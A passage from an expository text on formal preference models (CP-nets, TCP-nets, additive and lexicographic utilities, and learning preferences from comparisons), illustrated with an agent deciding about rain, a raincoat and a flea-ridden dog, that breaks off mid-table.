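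Lorini's basic notion of desire uses the worst states as the standard instead of the best, so an agent desires *p* if none of its worst states has *p*. The worst state under ranking 1 has rain, fleas and no coat, so the agent desires a coat on this definition, whereas on the best-state reading it desires no coat. Lorini calls the worst-state approach pessimistic and the best-state approach optimistic. Oddly, his definition implies that an agent that desires a coat also desires a coat together with fleas, because if none of the worst states has a coat, none has both a coat and a flea-ridden dog. Strong desire does not have this consequence. Lorini also uses the term "conditional desire" differently, for what the agent would desire if it came to desire something else.

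### Desires as gains and losses

A fourth reading, which some computer scientists call utilitarian, treats each desire as a contribution to utility. A desire for *p* given *q* raises the utility of states where *q* and *p* both hold, or lowers the utility of states where *q* holds and *p* does not. It has no effect where *q* is false. The simplest version adds up these gains and losses across all the agent's desires to get the utility of each state. A preference order satisfies a set of desires if some choice of positive amounts for the gains and losses produces that order.

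Gains and losses can lead to different preferences. Suppose an agent gains 4 from being out of the rain and 2 from a flea-free dog, and its only other desire is for a coat in the rain, with a size of 5. If its dog has no fleas, the utilities are:

| State | Coat in the rain as a gain | Coat in the rain as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the rain, with or without a coat | 6 | 6 |
| In the rain with a coat | 7 | 2 |
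| In the rain without a coat | 2 | −3 |

In both columns the agent prefers to wear a coat in the rain, by the same margin of 5. But if the desire is a gain, the agent will go out into the rain to wear its coat, and if the desire is a loss, it will stay in. A learner that asks only about states in the rain can't tell these agents apart. It has to compare states with rain to states without it. Even that would fail if the size of the desire were 1 instead of 5, because both versions would then produce the same ranking of all eight states.

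The utilitarian reading also allows exceptions, but the general desire still applies and the specific one outweighs it. For example, suppose the agent loses 1 point whenever it wears a coat and 2 points whenever it is in the rain without one. With the same gains of 4 and 2 points for D and F, these losses give exactly ranking 1. In the rain, the agent still dislikes wearing a coat, but it dislikes getting wet more. If it lost only half a point for getting wet, it would leave the coat off in the rain too. This reading is useful for building a whole ranking from a short list of desires, but the learner must choose the amounts, and comparisons between states that are certain only narrow them down.

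### Conditional preference networks

A learner that uses the all-else-equal reading may end up with a large number of conditional statements. Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, organise them in a graph and date from 1999. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, give the full theory, which starts from an idea in multiattribute utility theory. A set of features *X* is preferentially independent of the remaining features *Y* if, for all values *x*₁ and *x*₂ of *X* and all values *y*₁ and *y*₂ of *Y*:

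*x*₁*y*₁ is at least as good as *x*₂*y*₁ exactly when *x*₁*y*₂ is at least as good as *x*₂*y*₂.

In other words, the agent's preferences over *X* stay the same whatever fixed values the other features have. Conditional preferential independence requires this only when a third set of features, *Z*, is held fixed. In the running example, F is preferentially independent of D and C. The coat is not preferentially independent of the other two features, but once we fix whether the agent is in the rain, its preference about the coat doesn't depend on fleas.

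Building a CP-net takes two steps. For each feature, the user first identifies its parents, which are the other features that can affect the preferred value. The user then fills in a preference table with one row for each combination of the parents' values, and each row gives the preferred value of the feature, all else equal. The graph has an arrow from each parent to the feature that depends on it. In the running example, C depends on D, while D and F have no parents:

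```
D ───► C        F
```

| Feature | Condition | Preferred value |
|---|---|---|
| D | none | D over ¬D |
| F | none | F over ¬F |
| C | D (out of the rain) | ¬C over C |
| C | ¬D (in the rain) | C over ¬C |

The four rows contain the directions of preference that Wellman and Doyle gave for their example. A net can be much smaller than the ranking it describes. With twenty binary features and at most two parents each, it has at most 80 rows, whereas there are about 550 billion pairs of states. The net stays small only if features have few parents, since each parent added to a feature doubles that feature's rows.

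CP-nets also connect the computer scientists' work with the older philosophical logic. Bienvenu and colleagues translate each row of a CP-net's tables into a preference statement and show that von Wright's 1963 logic can express every CP-net with binary features.

The arrows represent how preferences depend on one another, not causes, so an arrow from D to C does not mean that rain makes the agent put on its coat. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) contrasts this with its own proposal, which uses causal graphs to work out which independencies an agent's preferences ought to have. CP-nets can also represent norms. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) translates sets of obligations into nets, including obligations that apply only after someone has broken another one. The running example has the same structure if we read it as instructions to stay out of the rain, but to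 wear a coat if caught in it.

### What a net entails

A preference order satisfies a CP-net if it agrees with every row in every context where that row applies. The net entails that one state is better than another if every order that satisfies the net ranks them that way. Rankings 1, 2 and 3 all satisfy the example's net, but they differ on whether being out of the rain with fleas and no coat is better than being in the rain with a coat and a flea-free dog, so the net entails neither answer.

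To establish that a comparison is entailed, we can look for a flipping sequence. An improving flip changes one feature to the preferred value in its table, given the current values of its parents. Suppose the agent is in the rain without a coat, its dog has no fleas, and we want to show that being out of the rain with a coat on would be better:

1. The agent puts on the coat. This is an improvement because it is in the rain.
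2. The agent goes indoors with the coat on. This is an improvement because D is preferred to ¬D.

Each flip is an improvement in every preference ordering that satisfies the net, and preference is transitive, so the net entails that the final state is better than the first. But if the agent goes indoors first, putting on the coat is no longer an improvement, and the sequence can't reach the final state.

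Boutilier and colleagues prove that this method is complete for acyclic nets, in which no feature depends on itself through a chain of arrows. If an acyclic net has no flipping sequence from *y* to *x*, then some order that satisfies the net ranks *y* above *x*. No sequence connects the flea-ridden dog out of the rain and the flea-free dog in the rain in either direction, because no improving flip gives the dog fleas or sends the agent out into the rain.

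Every acyclic net has at least one order that satisfies it. To construct one, we choose a feature without parents and rank all states with its preferred value above the rest. We then repeat this within each group, always choosing a feature whose parents we have already chosen. Choosing D, then F, then C gives ranking 1.

The tables also imply a priority that the user never stated. Being out of the rain with an unnecessary coat violates the rule about coats, while being in the rain with a coat violates the rule about rain. These two states differ only in D, so the net entails that the first is better. In general, violating a parent's rule is worse than violating a rule of one of its children, all else equal. The net may not determine whether one violation higher up is worse than two lower down. In one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, a diner prefers meat to fish as a main course, the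 preferred soup depends on the main course, and the preferred wine depends on the soup. These rules determine which of any two of the eight possible dinners is better, except when comparing a fish dinner with the right soup and wine to a meat dinner with both wrong. Extensions such as TCP-nets add statements about which features matter more.

### How hard it is to use a net

We can find the best state in an acyclic net by working through the graph from parents to children and giving each feature its preferred value, which takes one step per feature. This also works when circumstances fix some of the values. For example, if the agent is in the rain, we keep ¬D, choose F and then choose C. A net built on the all-else-equal reading can therefore also answer questions about the best state, provided the condition only fixes certain features.

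Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses this procedure to display medical records. In their example, a physician prefers to hide a CT scan and, when it is hidden, to show an X-ray with its regions marked, together with a graph of another test. If a viewer zooms in on part of the scan, the system keeps that view and recomputes the rest of the display, now showing the plain X-ray and a summary of the notes.

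A single swap is also easy because, as *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) notes, the answer is in the table of the feature that changes. Deciding whether a net entails a comparison between two states that differ in several features can be much harder. The difficulty depends on the shape of the graph. For binary features, with a limit on the number of parents in the acyclic cases, the main results are:

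| Shape of the graph | Difficulty of testing whether a comparison is entailed |
|---|---|
| Tree: each feature has at most one parent, with no cycles | Quadratic time with a flipping-sequence search; a linear-time test exists |
| Polytree: no cycles even if we ignore the direction of the arrows | Polynomial time |
| Acyclic, with at most one directed path between any two features | NP-complete |
| Acyclic, with no limit on the number of paths | At least as hard as NP-complete problems; Boutilier and colleagues left the exact level open |
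| General, with cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

In a tree, the search never has to undo a step. It starts from the state that is supposed to be worse and sets aside any feature at the bottom of the tree that already has its target value. It then flips a feature that can improve while none of its descendants can, and repeats. In the raincoat example, this means the coat goes on before the agent goes indoors. Even in a simple chain, some comparisons need a number of flips proportional to the square of the number of features, so the linear-time test must reach its answer without writing out the whole sequence.

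In a polytree, a feature can have several parents, and improving the wrong one first can lead to a dead end. The known method takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the number of parents. With at most three parents per feature, the bound on running time is proportional to the ninth power of the number of features.

"NP-complete" means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The solution here is a flipping sequence, and in acyclic nets with no limit on the number of parents, even the shortest one can be exponentially long and therefore slow to check. PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but researchers believe they are harder than NP-complete ones. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) proves PSPACE-completeness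 for general nets by translating planning problems into nets. Finding a flipping sequence resembles finding a plan, because a flip is like an action that has preconditions and changes one feature.

These results describe the worst cases as the number of features grows. With ten features, a computer can search every state and swap instantly. Larger problems may not need the full test. A seller who wants to list products in a sensible order for a customer only has to avoid ranking a product above one that the net entails is better. Boutilier and colleagues show that if the net is acyclic, a quick check of each pair is enough. The check compares two products on each feature where they differ but agree on everything that feature depends on. If one product has the better value on all of these features, the net can't entail that the other product is better.

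An organisation may need a separate net for each of its members. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, study acyclic nets in which the number of paths between features stays moderate. They find that testing whether all members, or a majority of them, prefer one outcome to another is NP-complete, as it is for a single net of this kind. Deciding whether there is an outcome that no other beats by majority is harder. Another way to address the difficulty is to change the language. Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, compare languages of conditional statements by how hard various questions are to answer in each, and introduce a family that balances expressiveness against this difficulty.

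### Cycles and indifference

Some consistent preferences can be expressed only by a net whose graph has a cycle. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers meat with red wine and fish with white wine, so her preferences for food and wine depend on each other. The agent who wants both shoes on, but would rather be barefoot than wear one, also has preferences that require a cycle.

Other cyclic nets are inconsistent. Suppose someone's rules are to wear a scarf exactly when she wears a hat, and to wear a hat exactly when she does not wear a scarf. Starting with both on, she improves her outfit at each step by taking off the hat, taking off the scarf, putting the hat back on, and putting the scarf back on. This returns her to where she started, so no preference order satisfies her rules. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that detecting such inconsistencies is also PSPACE-complete in general.

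Boutilier and colleagues considered only acyclic nets in most of their work. They found it hard to think of natural cyclic examples in many domains, because a cycle implies that all the features in it are equally important. Goldsmith and colleagues reply that acyclic nets can't capture human preferences even in some simple cases, such as the diner's. One way to avoid a cycle is to merge its features, for example by treating the main course and the wine as a single feature with four values. This preserves the preferences, but the merged feature has a larger table, and the learner loses the separate rules about food and wine.

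Indifference can also make a net inconsistent, even if the net has no cycle. Suppose our agent doesn't care whether it is in the rain, all else equal, but prefers to have a coat in the rain and not to have one out of it. Being out of the rain without a coat is then better than being out of the rain with one, which is as good as being in the rain with a coat, which is better than being in the rain without one. So the agent prefers being out of the rain without a coat to being in the rain without one, which contradicts its indifference to the rain. An agent whose preference about the coat depends on the rain therefore can't be indifferent to the rain in every context. If it only wants the coat to suit the weather, the learner can replace C with "the coat is right", and the agent can then be indifferent to the rain without contradiction.

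## Trade-offs between goals

The CP-net for the running example does not determine whether the agent stays out of the rain or keeps its dog free of fleas when it cannot do both. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that preference statements that hold all else equal don't determine trade-offs. The net does determine the best state, which would be enough if the agent could always reach it, but money, time and other constraints often rule that state out.

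### What goals leave open

Doyle and colleagues work out exactly how little a set of goals determines about an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent has several goals and no two of them depend on the same feature. If we change a state only by making some of its achieved goals fail, the original state is at least as good as the new one, and some preference orders that fit the goals rank it strictly higher. The goals imply nothing else. If neither of two states can be made from the other in this way, some preference order that fits all the goals ranks the first higher, and another ranks the second higher.

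The agent's goals do not rank a state where the agent is dry and its dog has fleas against one where the agent is wet and its dog has none. The CP-net also left this pair unranked. Doyle and colleagues conclude that an agent's goals alone do not always determine a unique choice. To get one, we need to add statements that compare the goals with each other.

### Desiring one condition over another

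In this logic, an agent desires *p* over *q*, written *p* ≥ *q*, if every state with *p* but not *q* is at least as good as every state with *q* but not *p*, whenever the two states agree on all the features that neither *p* nor *q* depends on. The desire is strict if *p* ≥ *q* holds and *q* ≥ *p* does not. A goal is the special case where *q* is ¬*p*.

For two single features out of *n*, the learner can test the statement with 2^(*n*−2) comparisons, one for each setting of the other features. In the running example, testing D over F takes two comparisons, one with the coat on in both states and one with it off in both.

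Desiring *p* over *q* does not make either a goal, since someone may prefer a cold to flu and want neither. But if F is a goal and the agent desires D over F, then D must be a goal too. When F holds (the dog is flea-free), having both D and F is at least as good as having D alone, which is at least as good as having F alone. When F does not hold (the dog has fleas), D alone is at least as good as F alone, which is at least as good as neither. So adding D does not make things worse in either case.

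A learner can sometimes chain these statements together. Suppose someone choosing a job desires a short commute over having her own office, and her own office over free lunches. Doyle and colleagues prove that she then desires a short commute over free lunches, as long as the first and last conditions (here, the commute and the lunches) are single features and no two of the three conditions share a feature.

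If she has her own office in both jobs:

1. A short commute and an office are at least as good as a short commute and free lunches, because she desires an office over lunches.
2. A short commute and free lunches are at least as good as an office and free lunches, because she desires a short commute over an office.

If she has no office in either job:

1. A short commute alone is at least as good as an office alone.
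2. An office alone is at least as good as free lunches alone.

In both cases, transitivity of the underlying preference order gives the result.

Relative desire can fail to be transitive when the conditions overlap. Under ranking 1, the agent strictly desires D over F. Every state with F also satisfies the condition "D or F", as does every state with D. There are therefore no pairs of states to compare for "F over (D or F)" or "(D or F) over D", and both statements are true by default. Transitivity would then imply that the agent desires F over D, which it does not. A program that reasons with these statements therefore has to check which features they share before it chains them.

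### Three trade-offs behind the same swaps

To see when the agent desires D over F, let *d*, *f* and *m* be the weights of staying out of the rain, having a flea-free dog and having the right coat. If the agent has its coat on, going indoors gains *d* but makes the coat wrong, so the net gain is *d* − *m*. If it has its coat off, going indoors also makes its clothing right, so the gain is *d* + *m*. Getting rid of the fleas gains *f* in either case. Three outcomes are possible, apart from ties:

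| Weights | Coat on | Coat off | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* is greater than *f* + *m* | Keeps D | Keeps D | Ranking 1: (4, 2, 1) |
| *f* is greater than *d* + *m* | Keeps F | Keeps F | Ranking 2: (2, 4, 1) |
| *d* and *f* differ by less than *m* | Keeps F | Keeps D | Ranking 3: (4, 3, 2) |

The agent with ranking 3 desires neither D nor F over the other. The three rankings agree on every swap, so a learner can tell these agents apart only with comparisons in which both goals change at once.

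Trade-offs also depend on the framing. If we replace C with "the coat is right" and hold that fixed, the agent's clothing is right in both states or wrong in both, so *m* cancels out. The agent then desires D over F whenever *d* is greater than *f*, and ranking 3 here gives D an unconditional advantage over F. Both framings are correct, but the original holds the coat itself fixed, while this one holds its suitability fixed.

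### Importance in TCP-nets

*On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2011) adds trade-offs to CP-nets to form TCP-nets. One feature is more important than another if the agent prefers the state with the better value of the first feature whenever two states differ only in those two features. When the features are goals, this definition is the same as relative desire with a strict preference in every context.

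Suppose a man prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. His only clean clothes are a black velvet jacket, white velvet trousers, a white silk jacket and black silk trousers, and his wife forbids him to mix velvet and silk. He can't wear all black, so his separate preferences for jacket and trousers don't determine what he should wear. If we add the importance statement that he cares more about the jacket's color than the trousers', he should wear the black velvet jacket with the white velvet trousers.

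Importance is different from dependence. A traveller may judge airlines only by their service, however long the journey, and still care more about the journey's length than about the airline. A TCP-net therefore has separate arrows for the two relations. It also has a third kind of link, with a table, to specify how importance varies with other features. In one example, a traveller flying to a conference likes to break up a daytime flight with a stopover. The stopover is more important to him than business class if he flies with KLM, because he can visit the casino at Amsterdam's airport, but less important if he flies with British Airways, because he finds it hard to smoke at Heathrow.

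Importance statements can contradict one another. For example, goal A can't be more important than B, B more important than C, and C more important than A, because the agent's preferences would then form a cycle. Brafman and colleagues prove that a TCP-net is consistent if its arrows form no cycle under any setting of the features that decide importance. For this test, we also draw an arrow from each of those features to the two features whose relative importance it decides.

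Ranking 1 passes the test if we add an arrow to show that D is more important than F. Ranking 3 fails because, in it, the coat decides whether D or F is more important. This adds an arrow from C to D, which forms a circle with the CP-net's existing arrow from D to C. The statements are still consistent, since ranking 3 satisfies them. Passing the test guarantees that statements are consistent, but statements that fail it may be consistent too.

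The definition of importance compares only pairs of features, because Brafman and colleagues think that users would find statements about more than two unnatural and that such statements would make reasoning harder. This limits what importance statements can express. In the framing D, F, "the coat is right", no statement about a pair of features distinguishes ranking 1 from ranking 3. In both, D is more important than F, and F is more important than the right coat. But the agent with ranking 1 prefers D alone to F and the right coat together, and the agent with ranking 3 does not.

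The definition is also very strict when features have more than two values. If departure time is more important than airline, the slightest improvement in departure time outweighs any change of airline, however bad. Brafman and colleagues suggest that a traveller might accept a worse airline only if it is still among her favourites. We can express this by merging the two features into one, as with the diner's food and wine.

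### Strict priority

An agent with a lexicographic order ranks its goals by priority. If two states differ on the first goal, it prefers the one that achieves it. Otherwise it compares them on the second goal, and so on. Ranking 1 is lexicographic, with D first, F second and the right coat third. Ranking 2 puts F before D. Ranking 3 is not lexicographic in this framing.

Strict priority is a much stronger claim than pairwise importance, because the first goal has to outweigh all the others combined. A learner can test it with few questions if every feature is a strict goal and the agent's preference between two states never depends on the goals they have in common. For each goal except the last, the learner asks whether the agent would rather have that goal alone or all the lower goals together. For ranking 1, this means comparing D alone with F and the right coat together, and then F alone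 with the right coat alone.

With binary features, we can always use weights to represent a strict priority (lexicographic) order over goals. Each weight has to exceed the sum of the weights below it, and the smallest whole numbers that work are the powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on). With twenty goals, the first weighs 524,288 times as much as the last. We can therefore infer very little from these weights about how strongly the agent feels about any goal.

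Fixed weights cannot represent a lexicographic order when the features are amounts with no upper limit. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) gives the example of such an order on pairs of whole numbers. If the first number has weight *v* and the second has weight *w*, then *w* must be positive, because the agent prefers more of the second when the first is equal. But one unit of the first must outweigh any number of units of the second, so *v* would have to be greater than every multiple of *w*, which is impossible.

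Strict priority between goals is also less plausible when the goals concern amounts. An agent that put staying dry strictly ahead of keeping its dog free of fleas would leave the dog covered in them to avoid one more second of drizzle.

### Additive weights as inequalities

The most common way to add goals together is to give each one a weight, as in the three rankings. Analysts use the same model for graded goals. For example, *Evaluating childbirth options for women with obesity* scores each option from 0 to 1 on each goal, multiplies the scores by weights that sum to 1, and adds the results.

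In this model, every comparison gives a linear inequality in the goal weights. The weights of goals that both states achieve cancel out. If the agent prefers D alone to F with the right coat, then *d* > *f* + *m*, and the opposite preference reverses the inequality. The learner can look for weights that satisfy all the inequalities. When answers contain mistakes, it has to fit the weights statistically instead.

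In each of the three rankings, three inequalities imply all the others:

| Ranking | Inequalities | Possible ratios of *d* to *f* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *d* > *f* + *m*, *f* > *m*, *m* > 0 | Anything above 1 |
| 2 | *f* > *d* + *m*, *d* > *m*, *m* > 0 | Anything between 0 and 1 |
| 3 | *d* > *f*, *f* > *m*, *f* + *m* > *d* | Anything between 1 and 2 |

The weights that fit a ranking form a region. Under ranking 1, the weights (4, 2, 1) and (1,000, 2, 1) produce the same preferences. Under ranking 3, D weighs less than twice as much as F, because *d* is less than *f* + *m* and *m* is less than *f*. If we scale the weights to add up to 100, *d* lies between 33⅓ and 50, *f* between 25 and 50, and *m* between 0 and 33⅓. Even with all 28 answers and no mistakes, the learner can't narrow these ranges. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) describes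 the same situation for probabilities, where an order that fits one set of probabilities fits a whole convex set of them, so any average of two solutions is also a solution.

More goals can narrow the region, especially if many of them are small and equal. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, recounts how the statistician Bruno de Finetti derived numerical probabilities in 1935 by comparing events with an unlimited supply of equally likely ones. To apply this idea to goals, suppose an agent likes biscuits and each additional biscuit adds the same amount of utility. If it would give up seven biscuits but not eight to stay out of the rain, and three but not four to rid its dog of fleas, then *d* is between 1.75 and 2.67 times *f*. Smaller biscuits would give a more precise answer. But this method depends heavily on the assumption that every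 biscuit counts equally, and the tenth may well be less welcome than the first.

### Five goals that no weights fit

If an agent's goals have additive weights, every group of features is preferentially independent of the rest, so the goals two states share never affect which one the agent prefers. A learner can test this directly, but an agent that always passes may still not have additive weights.

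De Finetti made the equivalent conjecture about probability in 1949. He proposed that if someone ranks events by how likely they are, and the ranking is complete, transitive and independent in this sense, with the impossible event at the bottom and the certain event at the top, then some assignment of probabilities fits it. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg disproved this in 1959 with an order over the subsets of five items. We can read the items as five goals, *a* to *e*, and each subset as the state that achieves exactly those goals. As Snow reports it, their order includes these four comparisons:

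| Preferred state | Other state | What the weights would have to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *c* and *d* | *b* and *e* | *a* + *c* + *d* > *b* + *e* |
| *a* and *e* | *c* and *d* | *a* + *e* > *c* + *d* |
| *b* and *c* | *a* and *d* | *b* + *c* > *a* + *d* |
| *d* | *a* and *c* | *d* > *a* + *c* |

The four left-hand sides add up to 2*a* + *b* + 2*c* + 2*d* + *e*, and so do the four right-hand sides. The total would have to be greater than itself, so no weights satisfy all four inequalities.

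We still need a full order that contains these comparisons and respects independence. One way to build it is to start with weights that make all four comparisons ties:

1. Give *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* the weights 1, 2, 10, 11 and 20. The totals in the four rows are then 22 and 22, 21 and 21, 12 and 12, and 11 and 11.
2. Rank the 32 states by their totals. Nine pairs of states tie. If we remove the goals that the two states in a pair share, each pair reduces to one of the four rows.
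3. Break every tie in the direction given by the table. For example, *d* beats *a* and *c*, so *d* and *e* beat *a*, *c* and *e*.

No three states have the same total, so breaking ties can't create a cycle, and the order is complete and transitive. The order respects independence because shared goals affect neither the difference between two totals nor how we break a tie. All five features are strict goals, since adding one always raises the total.

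Snow shows where such an order goes wrong if we think of choices as trade-offs. He writes about degrees of belief, but the argument works the same way for goals. Suppose the agent can also compare advantages, such as the advantage of having *d* instead of *c*. The four preferences then imply:

1. The advantage of *a* over nothing is greater than the advantage of *c* and *d* over *e*, because *a* and *e* beat *c* and *d*.
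2. The advantage of *c* and *d* over *e* is greater than the advantage of *b* over *a*, because *a*, *c* and *d* beat *b* and *e*.
3. The advantage of *b* over *a* is greater than the advantage of *d* over *c*, because *b* and *c* beat *a* and *d*.
4. The advantage of *d* over *c* is greater than the advantage of *a* over nothing, because *d* beats *a* and *c*.

So the advantages are cyclic, even though the preferences are not. An agent that decides by weighing advantages consistently can't have this order. But the definition of a preference order doesn't require an agent to weigh advantages, and Snow does not claim that someone with such an order of beliefs is irrational.

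Kraft and his colleagues also found what de Finetti's conditions were missing, and Dana Scott restated it in 1964. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) gives Scott's version. Applied to goals, it covers any list of comparisons in which the first state is at least as good as the second. If each goal occurs as often among the first states as among the second, every comparison in the list must be a tie. An order has additive weights exactly when it passes this test for lists of every length. The four comparisons above fail it because *a*, *c* and *d* occur twice on each side, *b* and *e* occur once, and none of the comparisons is a tie. If no weights fit the agent's answers, some list of those answers, possibly with repeats, fails the test, and the learner can ask about them again to check for mistakes.

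The problem can't arise in the running example. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) notes that with fewer than five items every order of this kind has additive weights. With five or more, a learner can't infer additivity from independence.

Independence is a substantial assumption. Voting theorists call orders with this property completely separable. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018) cites a proof by Hodge and TerHaar that, as the number of features grows, a randomly chosen order almost certainly has no group of features that is independent of the rest. Real agents' preferences are not random, but a learner still needs evidence that their goals are independent before it relies on weights.

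### Features that interact

In the framing D, F, C, even the running example has no additive weights. A positive weight for the coat would make it desirable everywhere, and a negative weight would make it undesirable everywhere. A generalised additive utility avoids this by adding up terms for small groups of features instead of terms for single features:

*U*(*x*) = *u*₁(*x*₁) + *u*₂(*x*₂) + … + *u*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

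Here each *x*ᵢ contains the values of one group of features, and the groups can overlap. Two groups are enough for our agent, one containing D and C and the other containing only F. Under ranking 1, the first term is 5 when the agent is out of the rain without a coat, 4 when it is out of the rain with a coat, 1 when it is in the rain with a coat, and 0 when it is in the rain without one. The second term is 2 when the agent has no fleas and 0 when it has them. These terms reproduce the whole ranking.

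The groups also show which trade-offs can depend on context. D and C share a term, so the value of getting out of the rain depends on the coat, and the trade-off between D and F can too. Similarly, the agent who wants both shoes on but would rather be barefoot than wear one needs a joint term for the two shoes in her utility. What she would give up for the left shoe depends on whether she has the right shoe on.

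This flexibility makes the model harder to test. If we put all the features in one group, we can represent any complete preference order over finitely many states, but we learn nothing about its structure. The model is informative only if the groups are small. A table for a group of *k* binary features has 2^*k* entries, so with large groups there are also, once again, too many numbers to learn.

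The structure of a TCP-net can help a learner choose a compact utility function, according to *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* (2012). In that approach, users state preferences and importance in words and the system organises the statements into a net, so users don't have to draw the net or fill in complete tables.

### Trade-off ratios and exchange rates

People often attach numbers to trade-offs. In *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, McGeachie (2007) considers a homeowner who says that colour is five times as important as price when repainting. He interprets this to mean that utility increases five times as fast in the direction of better colour as in the direction of better price. This constrains the partial derivatives of the utility function, which are the rates at which utility changes when one feature changes and the others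 stay fixed.

McGeachie's method also accepts looser statements. In his example, a man shopping for a laptop prefers a $1,500 machine with a 3 GHz processor to a $2,000 machine with a 3.4 GHz processor. He later adds that weight is more important than price, and that he prefers a 4.5-pound machine with a 12-inch screen for $1,700 to a 6-pound machine with a 14-inch screen for $1,800. McGeachie combines such statements with preferences that hold when all else is equal, and constructs a generalised additive utility function that fits them. The shopper doesn't have to state which features are independent of each other.

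A ratio of importance means little without units. McGeachie mentions a traveller who would pay $50 more to save an hour. If we measure time in hours and price in dollars, time is fifty times as important to her as price. If we measure time in minutes instead, the ratio falls to five-sixths, although her preferences have not changed.

The exchange rate between two goals has explicit units. It is how much of one goal the agent must gain to be indifferent about giving up one unit of the other. For the traveller, it is $50 an hour. When the changes are very small, economists call this rate the marginal rate of substitution.

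If an agent is indifferent between two states, we can use them to calculate an exchange rate between its goals. Suppose we replace D with the number of minutes the agent spends in the rain and F with the number of fleas on its dog. If the agent is indifferent between 10 minutes with 50 fleas and 16 minutes with 20 fleas, it accepts six more minutes of rain to remove 30 fleas. The exchange rate over this range is five fleas per minute. The rate might be different elsewhere, since an agent that is already soaked may mind another minute so little that it would accept it to remove a single flea.

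The weights that analysts ask for in surveys differ from exchange rates. *Reconciling ACEA and MCDA*, a paper on measuring the value of healthcare, points out that "swing" weights rank the importance of the ranges over which the features vary. For example, price should get a small weight if the laptops on offer cost between $1,700 and $1,800, but a large one if they cost between $500 and $5,000, even if the shopper would pay the same amount in both cases for a laptop that is one pound lighter. Anyone who reports an exchange rate, whether for a person or a language model, should therefore give the units and the range.

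With graded features, comparisons can determine exchange rates much more precisely than they determine the weights of binary goals. An exchange rate is a ratio of the utility function's rates of change at a given point. Any smooth increasing transformation of the function multiplies those rates by the same factor, so the ratio depends only on the preference order. A learner can find an exchange rate by asking the agent to compare a fixed state with 15 minutes of rain to one with 16 minutes and 30 fleas, then to one with 16 minutes and 10 fleas, and so on, narrowing in on the number of fleas that leaves the agent indifferent. If the agent puts staying dry strictly first, the search never succeeds, because even removing every flea would not make up for another minute in the rain. With only the binary goals D and F, the learner has no quantity to adjust. It can find out which goal the agent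 gives up in each context, but how much it can learn about how close the choice was depends on which other goals it can add to either side.

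## Learning the rules from comparisons

We can read an agent's goals, conditions and trade-offs directly from its full ranking. A learner starts without that ranking, so it has to choose which comparisons to ask for or rely on comparisons that someone else has collected.

### A learner run by hand

Suppose the agent has ranking 1 and never makes a mistake. The learner starts with the 12 swaps. As we saw earlier, they show that D and F are strict goals and that the answers for C vary. To find out which feature makes them vary, the learner compares contexts that differ in only one feature. Changing whether the dog has fleas doesn't change the answer about the coat, but changing whether the agent is in the rain reverses it. The preference about the coat therefore depends on D.

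The learner now has the CP-net. Because preferences are transitive, the 12 answers determine 22 of the 28 comparisons. In four of the remaining six, the agent has to choose between a flea-free dog and staying out of the rain. In the last two, it has to choose between a flea-free dog and having the right coat. Fourteen strict rankings of the eight states still fit the answers, so the learner needs comparisons in which more than one feature changes.

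The learner first has the agent choose, with its coat on, between being out of the rain with a flea-ridden dog and being in the rain with a flea-free one. An agent with ranking 1 chooses to stay out of the rain. This also settles the other three choices between D and F, because taking off the coat improves the dry state and makes the wet state worse. Two more comparisons, one between states in the rain and one between states out of it, show that the agent cares more about fleas than about dressing for the weather, which completes the ranking after 15 comparisons. An agent with ranking 3 would choose the flea-free dog in the first of these three comparisons, which would leave the other choices between D and F open, so the learner would need more comparisons.

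### When features vary together

Many learners can't choose which comparisons to ask about. An online shop, for example, may only have a record of which products its customers preferred. In such data, the options being compared often differ in several features.

Suppose our agent's dog catches fleas on every wet walk and never otherwise. Every comparison in the data is between a state with both D and F and a state with neither, and the agent always prefers the first. These answers fit an agent that wants both features, one that cares only about rain, one that cares only about fleas, or one that likes fleas more than it dislikes rain. If *d* and *f* are the weights of the two features and the coat is right in both states, we can infer only that *d* + *f* is positive. More comparisons of this kind would not help, but one between two states that differ only in F would show whether the agent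 likes or dislikes fleas in that context.

Even if the learner knows which of the changed features matter, it may not know under what conditions. *On Learning of Ceteris Paribus Preference Theories* (Sachdev, 2007) gives an example with four features, where the agent prefers a state with only the first feature to a state with only the second. Four rules entail this comparison. The agent may prefer the first feature to the second in every context, only when the third is absent, only when the fourth is absent, or only when both are absent. Each feature that has the same value in both states may or may not be a condition, so the number of rules doubles with each one. If two of ten features change, 256 rules entail the comparison.

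To rule out a feature as a condition, the learner needs to see the same preference again with that feature changed. Sachdev's exact learning algorithm therefore groups comparisons that make the same change and merges those whose contexts differ in only one feature. In our example, the agent prefers having no coat when it is out of the rain, both when its dog has fleas and when the dog has none. The algorithm merges these two comparisons into the rule that having no coat is desirable out of the rain.

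This algorithm requires the complete set of comparisons, and its running time grows with the number of features times the square of the number of comparisons. With a complete ranking over ten features, that product is nearly three trillion. The algorithm can also return redundant rules, because it can't distinguish a comparison that comes directly from one rule from one that follows from several rules by transitivity.

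### Entailing the data or merely fitting it

If the learner has only some of the comparisons, it must decide what it means for a set of rules to fit them. Lang and Mengin (2009), in *The Complexity of Learning Separable ceteris paribus Preferences*, study this question for separable CP-nets, in which no feature's preferred value depends on any other feature. They imagine a traveller who makes three choices between flights:

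| Preferred flight | Other flight | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
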